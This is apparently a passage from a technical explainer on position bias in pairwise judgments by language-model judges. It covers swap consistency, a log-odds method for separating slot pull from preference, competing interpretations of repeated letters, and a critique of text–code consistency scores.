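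In an example from political science, *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeated 493 identical pairwise requests, and the model named the same winner 98.6% of the time. Swapping the order changed the winner on 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, far more than the 1.4% expected from noise. The flips favoured the second-listed statement in the first study but showed almost no overall lean in the second. A tester who checked only how often the first-listed statement won would have missed the order effect in the second study.

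The comparison with repeat agreement makes small biases hard to see because it squares them. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.7, repeat agreement exceeds swap consistency by only 1 percentage point, while the primacy rate exceeds the recency rate by 10. A small bias that is the same on every pair is easier to detect in P − R, but biases that cancel across pairs show up only in the comparison with repeats.

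Both orders and the repeats should use the same temperature. Temperature 0 hides much of the noise, so at that setting nearly every flip looks like an effect of order.

### The study that set the pattern

Researchers had reported position bias in judges since 2023, usually as one of several problems. Shi and colleagues studied it specifically, using 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations. Twelve of the judges were closed models, and the three open-weight ones were all versions of Llama.

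On MT-Bench, the judges compared 30 models' answers to 80 questions with the answers from a single baseline, Vicuna-13B. Showing every pair in both orders took 4,800 calls per judge. On DevBench, a collection of software-development tasks, they compared 10 models' solutions with human-written ones, using a prompt that allowed ties. This took another 2,240 calls. The researchers also ran a sample of the prompts three times at a temperature of 1.

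Llama-3.3-70B was consistent on 80% of the MT-Bench pairs, close to the 82% of the best closed judges, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama-3.1-405B was consistent on 77%. Some of this inconsistency is noise, because judges can also change their answers when the order stays the same. Shi and colleagues measured stability as the share of runs that gave the most common answer, so a 2–1 split scores 0.67 even though only one of the three possible pairs of runs agrees. With two options, Llama-3.3-70B's stability of 0.96 means that two runs agree about 92% of the time, and Llama-3.1-405B's 0.93 means that they agree about 86% of the time. Swapping the candidates therefore lowered agreement by roughly 12 and 9 points respectively.

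Llama-3.1-8B's 69% consistency on MT-Bench is hard to use because a quarter of its judgments failed, for example by breaking the answer format or exceeding the input limit. On DevBench, none of its judgments failed, but it was consistent on only 47% of pairs.

The study's best-known finding is that judges are more consistent when the answers differ more in quality. Part of this pattern arises because the researchers measured quality from the judges' own verdicts and counted each inconsistent pair as half a win for both models. A judge that flips on every pair therefore gives every model a win rate of 50%, so its low consistency always coincides with a measured quality gap of zero.

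Brocai and Becker found the same pattern using human ratings, which avoid this circularity. Gemma-3-12B was consistent 57% of the time on pairs of school texts that teachers had rated as nearly equal in difficulty, and 96% of the time on the pairs they had rated furthest apart. A judge's swap consistency therefore depends heavily on the pairs in the test, so figures from different collections can't be used to rank judges.

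### Results under forced choice

The table shows how often each of the three outcomes occurred when several open-weight models judged pairs of texts. The figures for school texts and student essays come from Brocai and Becker, those for writing samples from pairwiseLLM, and those for news summaries from Zarei and colleagues.

| Judge | Texts and prompt | Same candidate | First slot twice | Second slot twice |
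|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | School texts | 22% | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | School texts | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | School texts | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | Student essays | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Writing samples, "impartial evaluator" prompt | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Writing samples, five-step prompt | 88% | 1% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | News summaries, article shown first | 47% | 52% | 1% |
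| DeepSeek-V3.1 | News summaries, article shown last | 67% | 7% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | News summaries, article shown first | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | News summaries, article shown last | 76% | 11% | 12% |

Few of these judges have a fixed preference for one slot. Ministral-3-14B was about equally consistent on both collections, but nearly all its flips favoured the first slot on school texts and the second on essays. DeepSeek-V3 switched which slot it favoured on the same 190 pairs when the researchers changed the instructions, even though both prompts told it to disregard the order. Testers therefore can't use the slot preference they measure with one prompt to correct results from another.

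For DeepSeek-V3.1, moving the article from the top of the prompt to the bottom changed both the flip rate and the direction of the flips. With the article first, 627 of its 639 flips went the same way, so noise explains very few of them, even though its 47% consistency is close to what random choices would produce.

Gemma-3-4B comes closest to always choosing the same position. On school texts, it chose the first position in about 89% of all calls. On student essays, it chose the same essay in both orders for 34% of pairs, and all its flips favoured the first position.

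Judges of translations fall in a similar range. In *FiRE* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, used as judges under the FiRE method, were both consistent on 76.5% of pairs. Among three older models built to rank translations, consistency fell as model size increased. The smallest, MT-Ranker-Base, scored higher than both DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, while MT-Ranker-Large scored 68.5% and MT-Ranker-XXL 62.7%.

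### Results by criterion and language

Most of these tests used English texts and a single question. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, gave 12 judges 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages. The judges compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and could declare a tie on each. Eight of the judges were open-weight. Their results, averaged over languages and criteria, cover only the comparisons with a readable verdict in both orders:

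| Judge | Same verdict | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Tie in one order only | Readable in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.0% | 3.9% | 4.0% | 14.1% | 97.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70.9% | 14.5% | 1.5% | 13.1% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.1% | 4.9% | 5.7% | 21.3% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.8% | 8.5% | 3.5% | 24.2% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.2% | 21.9% | 3.6% | 19.3% | 70.7% |
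| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% | 34.0% | 7.5% | 14.8% | 65.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41.9% | 18.8% | 4.3% | 35.0% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.1% | 45.7% | 3.5% | 19.7% | 60.4% |

A judge that chose at random among A, B and a tie, with equal probabilities, would give the same verdict in both orders on only a third of pairs, so the 50% reference point doesn't apply here. Phi-4-mini's 41.9% could include a good deal of noise. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between 45.7% and 3.5% is much clearer evidence of position bias than its low consistency.

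Qwen3-32B has almost no lean toward either position, yet nearly a third of its verdicts changed when the order was swapped. Most of those changes were between a tie and a winner. Mikhailov and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so it is impossible to tell how many of the changes would have occurred without a swap.

Across all 12 judges, the first slot won in both orders more often than the second slot did, on every criterion. The gap was largest for relevance, at 17.9% against 2.9%, and smallest for naturalness, at 13.2% against 8.6%. Verdicts on overall quality were the most consistent, at 70.3%, compared with 61.9% for both relevance and truthfulness. A tester who checks only the overall verdict may overestimate how consistent the judge is on narrower criteria.

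| Language | Same verdict | First slot twice | Second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 73.4% | 11.5% | 2.2% |
| Hindi | 71.1% | 12.3% | 5.8% |
| Yoruba | 65.6% | 13.0% | 7.4% |
| French | 64.6% | 14.4% | 6.1% |
| English | 60.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Spanish | 59.4% | 17.4% | 2.9% |
| Norwegian | 59.1% | 16.9% | 2.9% |

English's position near the bottom is surprising, since models usually see more English than anything else in training. But the rows differ in more than language. The English part of the benchmark has 105 extra questions, and its answers come from older models. Mikhailov and colleagues also used one prompt for French and Hindi and a different one for the other languages, and DeepSeek-V3's results on the writing samples show how much a change of prompt can matter. In Yoruba, Phi-4-mini gave a readable verdict only 1.9% of the time, so it contributes little to that row.

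### Newer open-weight models

Few swap results exist for open-weight models from the second half of 2026. One is for Kimi-K3, whose technical report dates from July 2026. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used it as a judge to compare chatbot answers that differed only in the position of an advertisement. The judge answered six questions about each pair and could declare a tie. The table gives the average share of verdicts that changed when the order was swapped, including changes to or from a tie, for Kimi-K3 and three older open-weight models.

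| Judge | Ad labelled as sponsored | Ad not labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 23.7% | 28.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 31.8% | 41.6% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33.3% | 40.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.1% | 47.0% |

These are high rates for large models, but the pairs are unusually close, since both answers contain the same information and nearly the same advertisement. The rate also varied widely with the question. With labelled advertisements, Kimi-K3 changed 14.2% of its verdicts about which answer seemed more trustworthy and 46.3% of its verdicts about which advertisement it would be more likely to click.

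When asked which answer it preferred overall, Kimi-K3 chose the answer shown first in 47% of its non-tied verdicts on labelled advertisements. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 36%, and Llama-4-Maverick in 54%. Ai and colleagues report no repeat runs, so the share of Kimi-K3's changed verdicts due to noise is unknown. Lukassen and colleagues subtracted the noise between repeat runs for Qwen3.8-27B, another 2026 model, and found that the remaining order effect was small.

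## What a verdict that follows the slot says about preference

A judge that picks slot A in both orders may have no preference between the two candidates, or it may prefer one of them, but less strongly than it favours the slot. It prints the same letters in both cases, but the probabilities of those letters usually differ, and a short calculation can separate the effect of the slot from any preference for a candidate.

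### Separating the slot from the candidate

The calculation uses log-odds, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 75% has about 1.1 and 90% has about 2.2. Probabilities below 50% have negative log-odds. If an open-weight judge answers with a letter straight away, its log-odds for slot A are the log-probability of the letter A minus the log-probability of B.

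Let b be the pull of the first slot and d the pull of candidate X over candidate Y. X's pull adds to the first slot's when X is there and works against it when X is in the second slot, so

log-odds of choosing the first slot when X is first = b + d

log-odds of choosing the first slot when X is second = b − d

Adding the two lines and halving the result gives b, the pull of the slot. Subtracting the second line from the first and halving the result gives d, the pull of X. A negative b means the judge favours the second slot, and a negative d means it favours Y.

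Suppose b is 2 and d is 0.5. The log-odds of choosing the first slot are 2.5 when X is first and 1.5 when X is second, which correspond to probabilities of 92% and 82%. A greedy judge prints A both times, so its verdict flips from X to Y. But the probability of choosing the first slot is 10 percentage points lower when X is second, because the judge leans towards X.

Without any slot pull, a judge with this preference would choose X 62% of the time. Averaging X's probabilities over the two orders (92% and 18%) gives only 55%, which correctly shows that X is preferred but understates the preference. Averaging X's log-odds instead gives 62%.

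A greedy judge picks X in both orders only if b + d is above zero and b − d is below zero. The inequalities are reversed for Y. The judge is therefore consistent only when the strength of its preference, |d|, exceeds the strength of its slot bias, |b|. At temperature 0, swap consistency is the share of pairs that meet this condition, so a low score can come from strong slot bias or from weak preferences.

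All four imaginary judges in this table print A in both orders:

| Judge | b | d | First slot, X first | First slot, X second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint slot pull, no preference | 0.2 | 0 | 55% | 55% |
| Strong slot pull, no preference | 4 | 0 | 98% | 98% |
| Moderate slot pull, weak preference | 2 | 0.5 | 92% | 82% |
| Strong slot pull, strong preference | 4 | 3 | 99.9% | 73% |

With the slot's pull removed, the judge in the bottom row would choose X 95% of the time.

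If the judge writes an explanation first, the letter's probability mostly reflects that explanation, so the tester has to run each prompt many times and count the letters. The count gives only a rough estimate when the judge strongly favors one letter, since 20 As in 20 runs show little more than that the log-odds of A are probably above 1.8.

### Checking that the two pulls add up

Under the model, the slot adds the same amount to the log-odds whichever candidate is in it. A single pair can't test this assumption, because its two measurements always yield values for the two unknowns.

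Exchanging the labels makes it possible to separate b into s, the pull of the first slot, and l, the pull of the letter A. With the usual labels, b equals s + l, and with the labels exchanged it equals s − l. Two orders and two labellings give four log-odds for three unknowns (d, s and l), which leaves one check, that d should be the same under both labellings.

In a second test, the tester changes one candidate in steps, for example by adding one more error to a program each time. This should change d and leave b unchanged. The tester can also calculate b for every pair in a collection and plot it against the size of d or the length of the texts. If b varies systematically, a single value of b for the judge will be wrong for many pairs.

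*BayesJudge* uses the same additive structure, with an extra term for ties that cancels out of the log-odds of one candidate over the other. These log-odds are 2θ + 2β in one order and 2θ − 2β in the other, where θ describes the pair and β describes the judge, so b is 2β and d is 2θ. For three judges of news summaries, the table shows the paper's estimates converted into b, and then into the share of non-tied verdicts that the first slot would win if the summaries were equally good.

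| Judge | β | b | First slot on an even pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | −0.22 | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −1.14 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | −4.70 | 1% |

A preference would outweigh Claude Haiku 4.5's bias towards the second slot only if it were strong enough for a judge without position bias to make the same choice 99% of the time.

These figures are indirect estimates. The researchers had only the letters the judges printed at temperature 0, so they inferred β from the verdicts on many pairs and an assumed spread of preferences across those pairs. A different assumption could change the size of β. They also used one β for each judge, which assumes that the slot's effect is the same for every pair. With an open-weight judge, the tester can check this by reading the probabilities.

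### Where the pull comes from

One proposed cause is causal attention. Nearly all language models are transformers, in which each layer updates every token with information from other tokens, a step called attention. When attention is causal, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that this restriction favours early tokens, more strongly in deeper networks.

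To see why, suppose there are three tokens, and each spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the first token makes up all of itself, half of the second token and a third of the third. The second layer averages these mixtures, so the first token's share of the third token rises to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 61%, while the third token's own share falls to 11%. In the simplified, attention-only network that Wu and colleagues analysed, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows.

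Position encodings, which mark each token's position, can work in the other direction. Common versions weaken attention between distant tokens, which should help the second candidate because it is closer to where the judge prints its letter. Wu and colleagues show that the two effects compete across layers. Their theory explains how a candidate's slot can influence the verdict, but it doesn't predict which slot a particular judge will favour.

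A model's attention to each option also predicts its final choice poorly. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models pick one answer from as many as 160. With 80 options, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini both chose early options too often, even though Llama's attention was spread fairly evenly and Phi's was greater for later options. These results may not apply to choosing between two long texts.

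A judge may favour a label instead of a slot. When Lin and colleagues reversed the numbering of the options, the preference for early options remained, so low numbers were not the main cause. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) replaced A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2, and GPT-4o's ranking of outcomes barely changed. But their method averages over both orders, which largely cancels any preference for a label, so the rankings could stay stable even if the model strongly favoured one letter.

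Training data may contribute too. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) used pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. On one dataset, DeepSeek-R1 picked the marked answer 60% of the time when it came first and 85% when it came second. They suggest that reasoning models learn from examples that start with long deliberation and end with a conclusion, and so treat whatever comes later as more carefully considered. When they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, DeepSeek models chose the second more often.

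That experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. The inserted phrase reads as if the writer is having second thoughts about the first answer, and ordinary prompts don't contain that reason to discount it. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, also had a larger gap on the same pairs (39% against 93%). The researchers attribute this to training data the DeepSeek models share.

### The slot next to the article

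Changing the layout of the prompt can reverse which slot a model favours, as it did for DeepSeek-V3.1 when Zarei and colleagues moved the article below the summaries. They used 200 science articles that the *Guardian* published between July and October 2025, after their models' training data ended. Four open-weight models summarised each article.

The longer summary won about 74% of decided comparisons at first, which would have made other influences hard to see. The researchers therefore set a target length for each summary of one tenth of the article's length. A program counted the words in each draft and sent it back for revision until it was within 10% of the target. The longer summary then won about 57% of decided comparisons.

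Each article has four summaries, which make six pairs per article and 1,200 pairs in total. Four judges compared every pair in both orders under forced choice, once with the article above the summaries and once with it below. Their flip rates ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b with the article last to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first. The table shows how often each judge chose the same slot twice, according to whether that slot was next to the article.

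| Judge | Article first: slot next to it | Article first: other slot | Article last: slot next to it | Article last: other slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 25.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 12.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 40.2% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 35.8% | 10.2% |

The models chose the slot next to the article more often in seven of the eight comparisons, although GPT-OSS-120b's 1-point lead with the article last could easily be chance. The exception is GPT-4o-mini, which favoured the second slot in both layouts. The study did not test why being next to the article helps. Position encodings that weaken attention over distance might make the nearer summary easier to check against the article.

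Some of the flips are noise. Zarei and colleagues repeated identical prompts for 50 of the articles, with the article placed last. GPT-OSS-120b changed 14.9% of its verdicts between runs, so noise could account for well over half of its 23.7% flip rate in that layout. The order of the summaries caused most of the flips by DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed 4.1% of its verdicts between runs, against a flip rate of 32.7%, and GPT-4o-mini changed 1.6%, against a flip rate of 45.9%.

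### Can a repeated letter mean "no preference"?

Mazeika and colleagues interpret order effects more favourably. They argue that models have learned to answer a forced choice with a fixed letter when both options seem equally good, so always answering A would indicate indifference.

In their example, GPT-4o chooses between a sum of money and a car. At $3,000 it answers A whichever option is listed first. At $10,000 it picks the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it picks the car in both. The model clearly responds to the content, and it repeats the letter only when the two options are close in value.

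But a judge with a constant pull towards one slot and no special way of reporting indifference would output the same letters. The next table assumes a pull of 2 towards slot A and a preference for money that grows with the amount.

| Sum offered | d (money over car) | Log-odds of A, money first | Log-odds of A, car first | Letters printed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −3 | −1 | 5 | B, A | Car twice |
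| $3,000 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | A, A | Slot A twice |
| $10,000 | 3.5 | 5.5 | −1.5 | A, B | Money twice |

All six letters match GPT-4o's, yet this imaginary judge isn't indifferent at $3,000. It slightly prefers the money.

Mazeika and colleagues' main evidence has the same limitation. They gave many models, most of them open-weight, forced choices between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome, a number for how much the model values it. The utilities predicted new choices much better when the researchers averaged over both orders, which counts choosing the same letter in both as a 50–50 split. Averaging would help just as much if a constant pull toward one slot caused the repeated letter, so the result supports averaging but doesn't show the cause.

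The difference matters for weak preferences. Mazeika and colleagues usually ran each prompt ten times. With b at 2 and d at 0.5, a judge would choose X about nine times out of ten when X came first and about two times out of ten when X came second. The average of 55% is too close to 50% to distinguish from indifference with so few runs.

If flips mark indifference, they should occur mainly on pairs that are hard to tell apart. Zarei and colleagues compared the wording and meaning of the summaries using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.876 when a judge flipped and 0.868 when it was consistent. The scores were also close on a second measure, based on who does what to whom in each summary (0.375 against 0.371).

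This counts only weakly against a simple version of the indifference account. Two summaries can be nearly identical except for one serious error, or very different but equally good. All the pairs were also very similar, which left little room for a gap. Zarei and colleagues themselves think that judges fall back on position when they can't separate the candidates by quality, which is close to Mazeika and colleagues' view. When Brocai and Becker measured closeness by teachers' ratings of difficulty instead of textual similarity, flips did concentrate on close pairs.

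Even that pattern doesn't settle the question, because a constant pull toward one slot also produces flips on close pairs, where |d| is smaller than |b|.

### When averaging hides a lock

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, warn against reading a 50–50 average as neutrality. They gave nine models, most of them closed, 18 dilemmas about values and asked for a single-letter answer. Each model answered every dilemma 20 times with the options in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times. Each option was B in 20 of those runs, so each won half the time, as it would have if the model had considered both and found them equal.

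To score how decided a model was, the researchers measured how far its average choice was from 50%, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-V4-Flash most often chose the same letter in both orders on all 18 dilemmas, so its score of 0.06 is weak evidence of neutrality. When the researchers let it reason before answering, that happened on only 4 dilemmas, and its score rose to 0.63. For Opus, the number of such dilemmas fell from 11 to 4 and the score rose from 0.34 to 0.64, although most of the rise came from switching from Anthropic's command-line program to direct access.

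Some matches between the two orders are due to luck. A model that answered by fair coin toss, 20 times in each order, would have the same majority letter in both with a probability of 0.339, so about 6 of 18 dilemmas would look locked. Opus's 11 locked dilemmas are unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.017), but Claude Sonnet 5's 9 could be (p ≈ 0.12). Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of locked items next to any averaged score, then measuring preferences on the remaining items. On the 7 dilemmas where its letter followed the content, Opus scored 0.62.

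Won and colleagues expect a neutral model to split its answers between the letters, so they would interpret Opus's 40 Bs as a fault in the measurement, whereas Mazeika and colleagues would interpret them as a sign of neutrality.

The DeepSeek result favours the first interpretation, since a model that was truly indifferent on all 18 dilemmas would be unlikely to choose clearly on most of them after reasoning. The result isn't conclusive, because reasoning could create a preference that didn't exist when the model answered immediately. Won and colleagues don't treat the model's answers after reasoning as its true values.

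DeepSeek-V4-Flash also shows how much a lock depends on the set-up. It answered B in 95% of its replies to the dilemmas, which were in Korean and were sent through software that left little room for reasoning. But its estimated slot pull was close to zero when it compared English summaries for *BayesJudge*, where it also replied with a single letter.

### Telling indifference from a lock

Forced-choice letters alone can't reveal how often a judge sees no difference. *BayesJudge* includes a proof that any split between two candidates is compatible with any rate of ties below 100%. A 60–40 split could come from a judge that never sees a tie, or from one that considers 90% of comparisons tied and divides its letters 60–40 on those as well as on the rest. The tester needs other observations, and three explanations of a repeated letter predict different results:

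| Observation | The letter stands for "no preference" | A slot pull outweighs a weak preference | The judge ignores the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair with an obvious winner | Picks the winner in both orders | Picks the winner if \|d\| exceeds \|b\| | Repeats the letter |
| Value of d on pairs with a repeated letter | Close to 0 | Often clearly above or below 0 | Close to 0 |
| Value of b as the preference grows | Shrinks | Stays the same | No preference to compare it with |
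| Prompt that allows ties | Declares ties | Keeps naming the slot unless the preference is very weak | Keeps naming the slot |

A judge's d is informative only if it also predicts the judge's lean in other versions of the test. If a judge repeats the letter A on a pair but has a d of 0.5 in favour of X, it should show a similar lean when the tester rewords the question or changes the labels. A d that changes sign each time is probably noise.

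The test that allows ties is the least reliable, because some judges rarely declare one. Zarei and colleagues offered DeepSeek-V3.1 a tie option with the article first. It declared a tie on only 1 of 1,200 pairs but chose the same slot twice on 70% of them. Either those choices did not express indifference, or the model avoids ties even when it is indifferent.

Obvious pairs are the best starting point because the tester needs only the letters the judge prints. The tester can pair a working program with one that won't run, or a summary of the article with a summary of a different article. If the judge names slot A in both orders even on these pairs, indifference is not a plausible explanation. If it picks the better candidate both times, its verdicts depend on the content, and the values of b and d on closer pairs can show whether it has a preference even when it repeats the same letter.

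## Whether a model prefers the same thing in words and in code

Telling a coding assistant that you like sparse comments only helps if the assistant can connect the phrase with programs that have few comments. Text–code consistency measures part of this ability. It is how often a judge's choice between two descriptions matches its choice between the programs they describe.

In May 2026, Mokhova and colleagues tested whether 13 models, ten of them open-weight, prefer the same solution in words and in code. Each model chose between two solutions to a programming problem, first from short descriptions and then from the code. Some models chose the same solution both times for nine pairs out of ten, but this was probably because they kept answering with the same letter.

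### The pairs and the prompts

The 2,944 pairs cover four traits, which the researchers checked in a survey of 25 software engineers. Commenting is the amount of explanation in the code. Modularity is how much the code is split into small functions and classes. Complexity is how much time and memory a program needs, and readability is how easy the code is to understand.

The researchers created contrasting versions of snippets by asking the open-weight CodeGemma-7B to rewrite those that scored low on a trait so that they scored high. They checked the rewrites by hand. About 14% produced different output from the original, but the researchers traced this to random test values and minor formatting differences, and kept them all. For readability, they selected snippets that were either more readable and less complex or less readable and more complex, so the results can't distinguish a preference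 for readable code from a preference for simpler code.

The descriptions contain very little detail. In the published examples on complexity, they are "More computationally complex code" and "Less computationally complex code". Both the description prompt and the code prompt include the programming problem, a question about which option the model would prefer, and an instruction to answer with only A or B. The researchers used greedy decoding and three prompt set-ups: a baseline, a variant labelled OC, and a few-shot prompt with two worked examples.

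Those two examples demonstrate the behaviour being tested, because each gives the same answer for the code and the descriptions. The answer is the first option in one example and the second option in the other. A model that copies this pattern can become more consistent without having any preference about code.

### The two scores

The Consistency Score (CS) is the share of pairs on which the model picks corresponding options in words and in code. Xu, Lin and colleagues had already used the same formula in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (2025), on 1,225 pairs of questions about opinions, values and economics. In one pair, the first question is whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate. In the second, the model is in charge of a summer camp and chooses between a competitive obstacle course and a team challenge.

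The Swap Adjustment Score (SAS) measures how often the model keeps its choice when the two options switch positions. It is 1 if the model always chooses the same candidate and 0 if it always chooses the same position. The paper doesn't make clear which choices the score covers. It seems to cover the code snippets, but it could also cover the descriptions, or count only pairs where the model keeps its choice in both forms. A judge that chooses at random would score 0.5 on either form alone and 0.25 if it had to keep its choice in both.

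The next table is based on the assumption that SAS covers one form. It also relies on the fact that the prompts put the description of a program in the same slot as the program itself.

| Imaginary judge | CS | SAS |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Has stable preferences that match in words and code | 1 | 1 |
| Has stable preferences that reverse between words and code | 0 | 1 |
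| Answers A for every description and B for every program | 0 | 0 |

A judge that always answers A gets a perfect CS whatever the options contain. Shuffling the options prevents this only if the tester shuffles the descriptions and the programs separately. If both keep the same order within a pair, the judge's two answers still match every time.

Adding the two scores doesn't solve the problem either, because the judge that always answers A, the one that tosses a coin and the one with reversed preferences all get a total of 1. Mokhova and colleagues nevertheless combined the two scores to choose models for a later experiment.

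### The results

The table gives CS first and SAS second. CodeGemma-7B is an extra model from an appendix, outside the main 13.

| Model | Kind | Baseline | OC | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | General | 0.35 / 0.14 | 0.36 / 0.15 | 0.67 / 0.48 |
| Llama3-70B | General | 0.68 / 0.55 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.72 / 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | General | 0.90 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.96 / 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | General | 0.80 / 0.20 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.81 / 0.00 |
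| DeepSeek-R1-14B | General | 0.92 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.00 |
| StarCoder2-15B | Code | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.51 / 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | Code | 0.53 / 0.02 | 0.73 / 0.04 | 0.73 / 0.17 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Code | 0.50 / 0.40 | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.63 / 0.53 |
| CodeGemma-7B | Code | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.30 / 0.00 | 0.76 / 0.32 |
| Prometheus-13B | Judge | 0.11 / 0.00 | 0.52 / 0.08 | 0.99 / 0.00 |
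| DeepSeek-GRM-16B | Judge | 0.49 / 0.13 | 0.80 / 0.17 | 0.45 / 0.04 |
| GPT-5-mini | Commercial | 0.25 / 0.63 | 0.21 / 0.61 | 0.29 / 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 | Commercial | 0.35 / 0.55 | 0.33 / 0.60 | 0.30 / 0.67 |
| Claude 4.5 | Commercial | 0.27 / 0.35 | 0.15 / 0.57 | 0.18 / 0.25 |

(The paper's tables call the OpenAI model GPT-5, but an appendix calls it GPT-5-mini.)

Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-14B behave much like the judge that always answers A. Their SAS of 0.00 means that they almost never chose the same candidate after the swap. Whichever choices SAS covers, the letters on at least one side of the comparison therefore don't show which candidate the models prefer. A CS of 0.90 or 0.92 then shows only that the letters matched.

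Prometheus-13B is nearest to the last imaginary judge. With a CS of 0.11 and an SAS of 0.00, it most likely chose one slot nearly every time for descriptions and the other for code. With the few-shot prompt, its CS rose to 0.99 while its SAS stayed at 0.00, as if the examples had led it to use one letter throughout. CodeGemma-7B's CS fell from 1.00 to 0.30 under the OC prompt, again with an SAS of 0.00. CS can evidently move across most of its range even when a model has no stable preference.

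Unreadable answers could also lower both CS and SAS if the software counts them as mismatches. That would be a plausible alternative explanation for StarCoder2-15B and Llama3-8B, which fell below 0.5 on both scores in the baseline set-up, but the results tables don't list these failures.

Qwen3-Coder-30B, with a CS of 0.50 and an SAS of 0.40, resembles the coin tosser more than any other open-weight model does. But over 2,944 pairs, a coin tosser's SAS would almost always fall between 0.48 and 0.52. If SAS covers one form, 0.40 is low enough to show that the slot influenced some of the model's verdicts. DeepSeek-GRM-16B has nearly the same CS (0.49), but its SAS of 0.13 means that it chose the same slot both times on most pairs.

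### How much agreement the scores guarantee

The two scores together put limits on how often a stable choice in code matched the choice in words. Suppose SAS covers the code. Llama3-70B then made stable choices on 55% of pairs and unstable ones on 45%. Its choices in words and code matched on 68% of pairs. Even if every unstable pair happened to match, the remaining 23% must be stable pairs, so

share of pairs both stable and matching ≥ CS + SAS − 1

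The share can't exceed 55% either, because only 55% of pairs were stable. Between 42% and 100% of Llama3-70B's stable choices therefore matched its choice in words. It is the only open-weight model whose baseline scores guarantee any stable matches.

GPT-5-mini's choices in words and in code matched on only 25% of pairs, but its choices in code were stable on 63%. So on at least 38% of all pairs, it made a stable choice in code that contradicted its choice in words. The same calculation gives at least 20% for Gemini 3 and at least 8% for Claude 4.5.

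This suggests that GPT-5-mini has partly stable preferences that reverse between words and code. However, its choices in words might have followed the order of the options instead. If the order wasn't balanced, GPT-5-mini could have gotten the same scores by always picking the first description and usually picking the second program. In all five published examples on complexity, the more complex program is option A.

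Scores this far below 0.5 are unusual in tests of this kind. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the options, the average consistency of 12 models ranged from 0.49 to 0.76, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 0.64 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct at 0.73. In the code study, all three commercial models scored well below chance, because of either the way they read programs or the arrangement of the slots.

### Models outside their usual role

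Some of the weak results reflect the prompt more than the judge. According to BigCode's *StarCoder2* model card, StarCoder2-15B is "not an instruction model" and responds poorly to commands. DeepSeek-Coder-33B is also a base model, so the two models' SAS values of 0.07 and 0.02 are weak evidence of how code training affects a judge. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B did far better.

The two specialised judges were also tested under conditions that differed from their training. According to KAIST AI, which developed Prometheus-13B, the model needs an instruction, one response, a scoring rubric and a reference answer, and it then writes feedback and gives a score from 1 to 5. Mokhova and colleagues gave it two candidates without a rubric or reference answer and told it to print a letter. DeepSeek-GRM was trained to write principles and critiques before scoring, and it improves further when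 it does this several times and votes, according to *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025). An answer-only prompt removes the written reasoning that this training was meant to improve.

Qwen3-8B has a similar problem. By default, it reasons before answering. The model card from Qwen, the Alibaba team that built it, warns against greedy decoding in that mode because it can cause endless repetition. The study lists greedy decoding among its settings but doesn't mention the reasoning mode. When Qwen3-8B reasons first, it averages 65.6% on the verified pairs in *CodeJudgeBench*, so its lock here probably depends on how the model is used.

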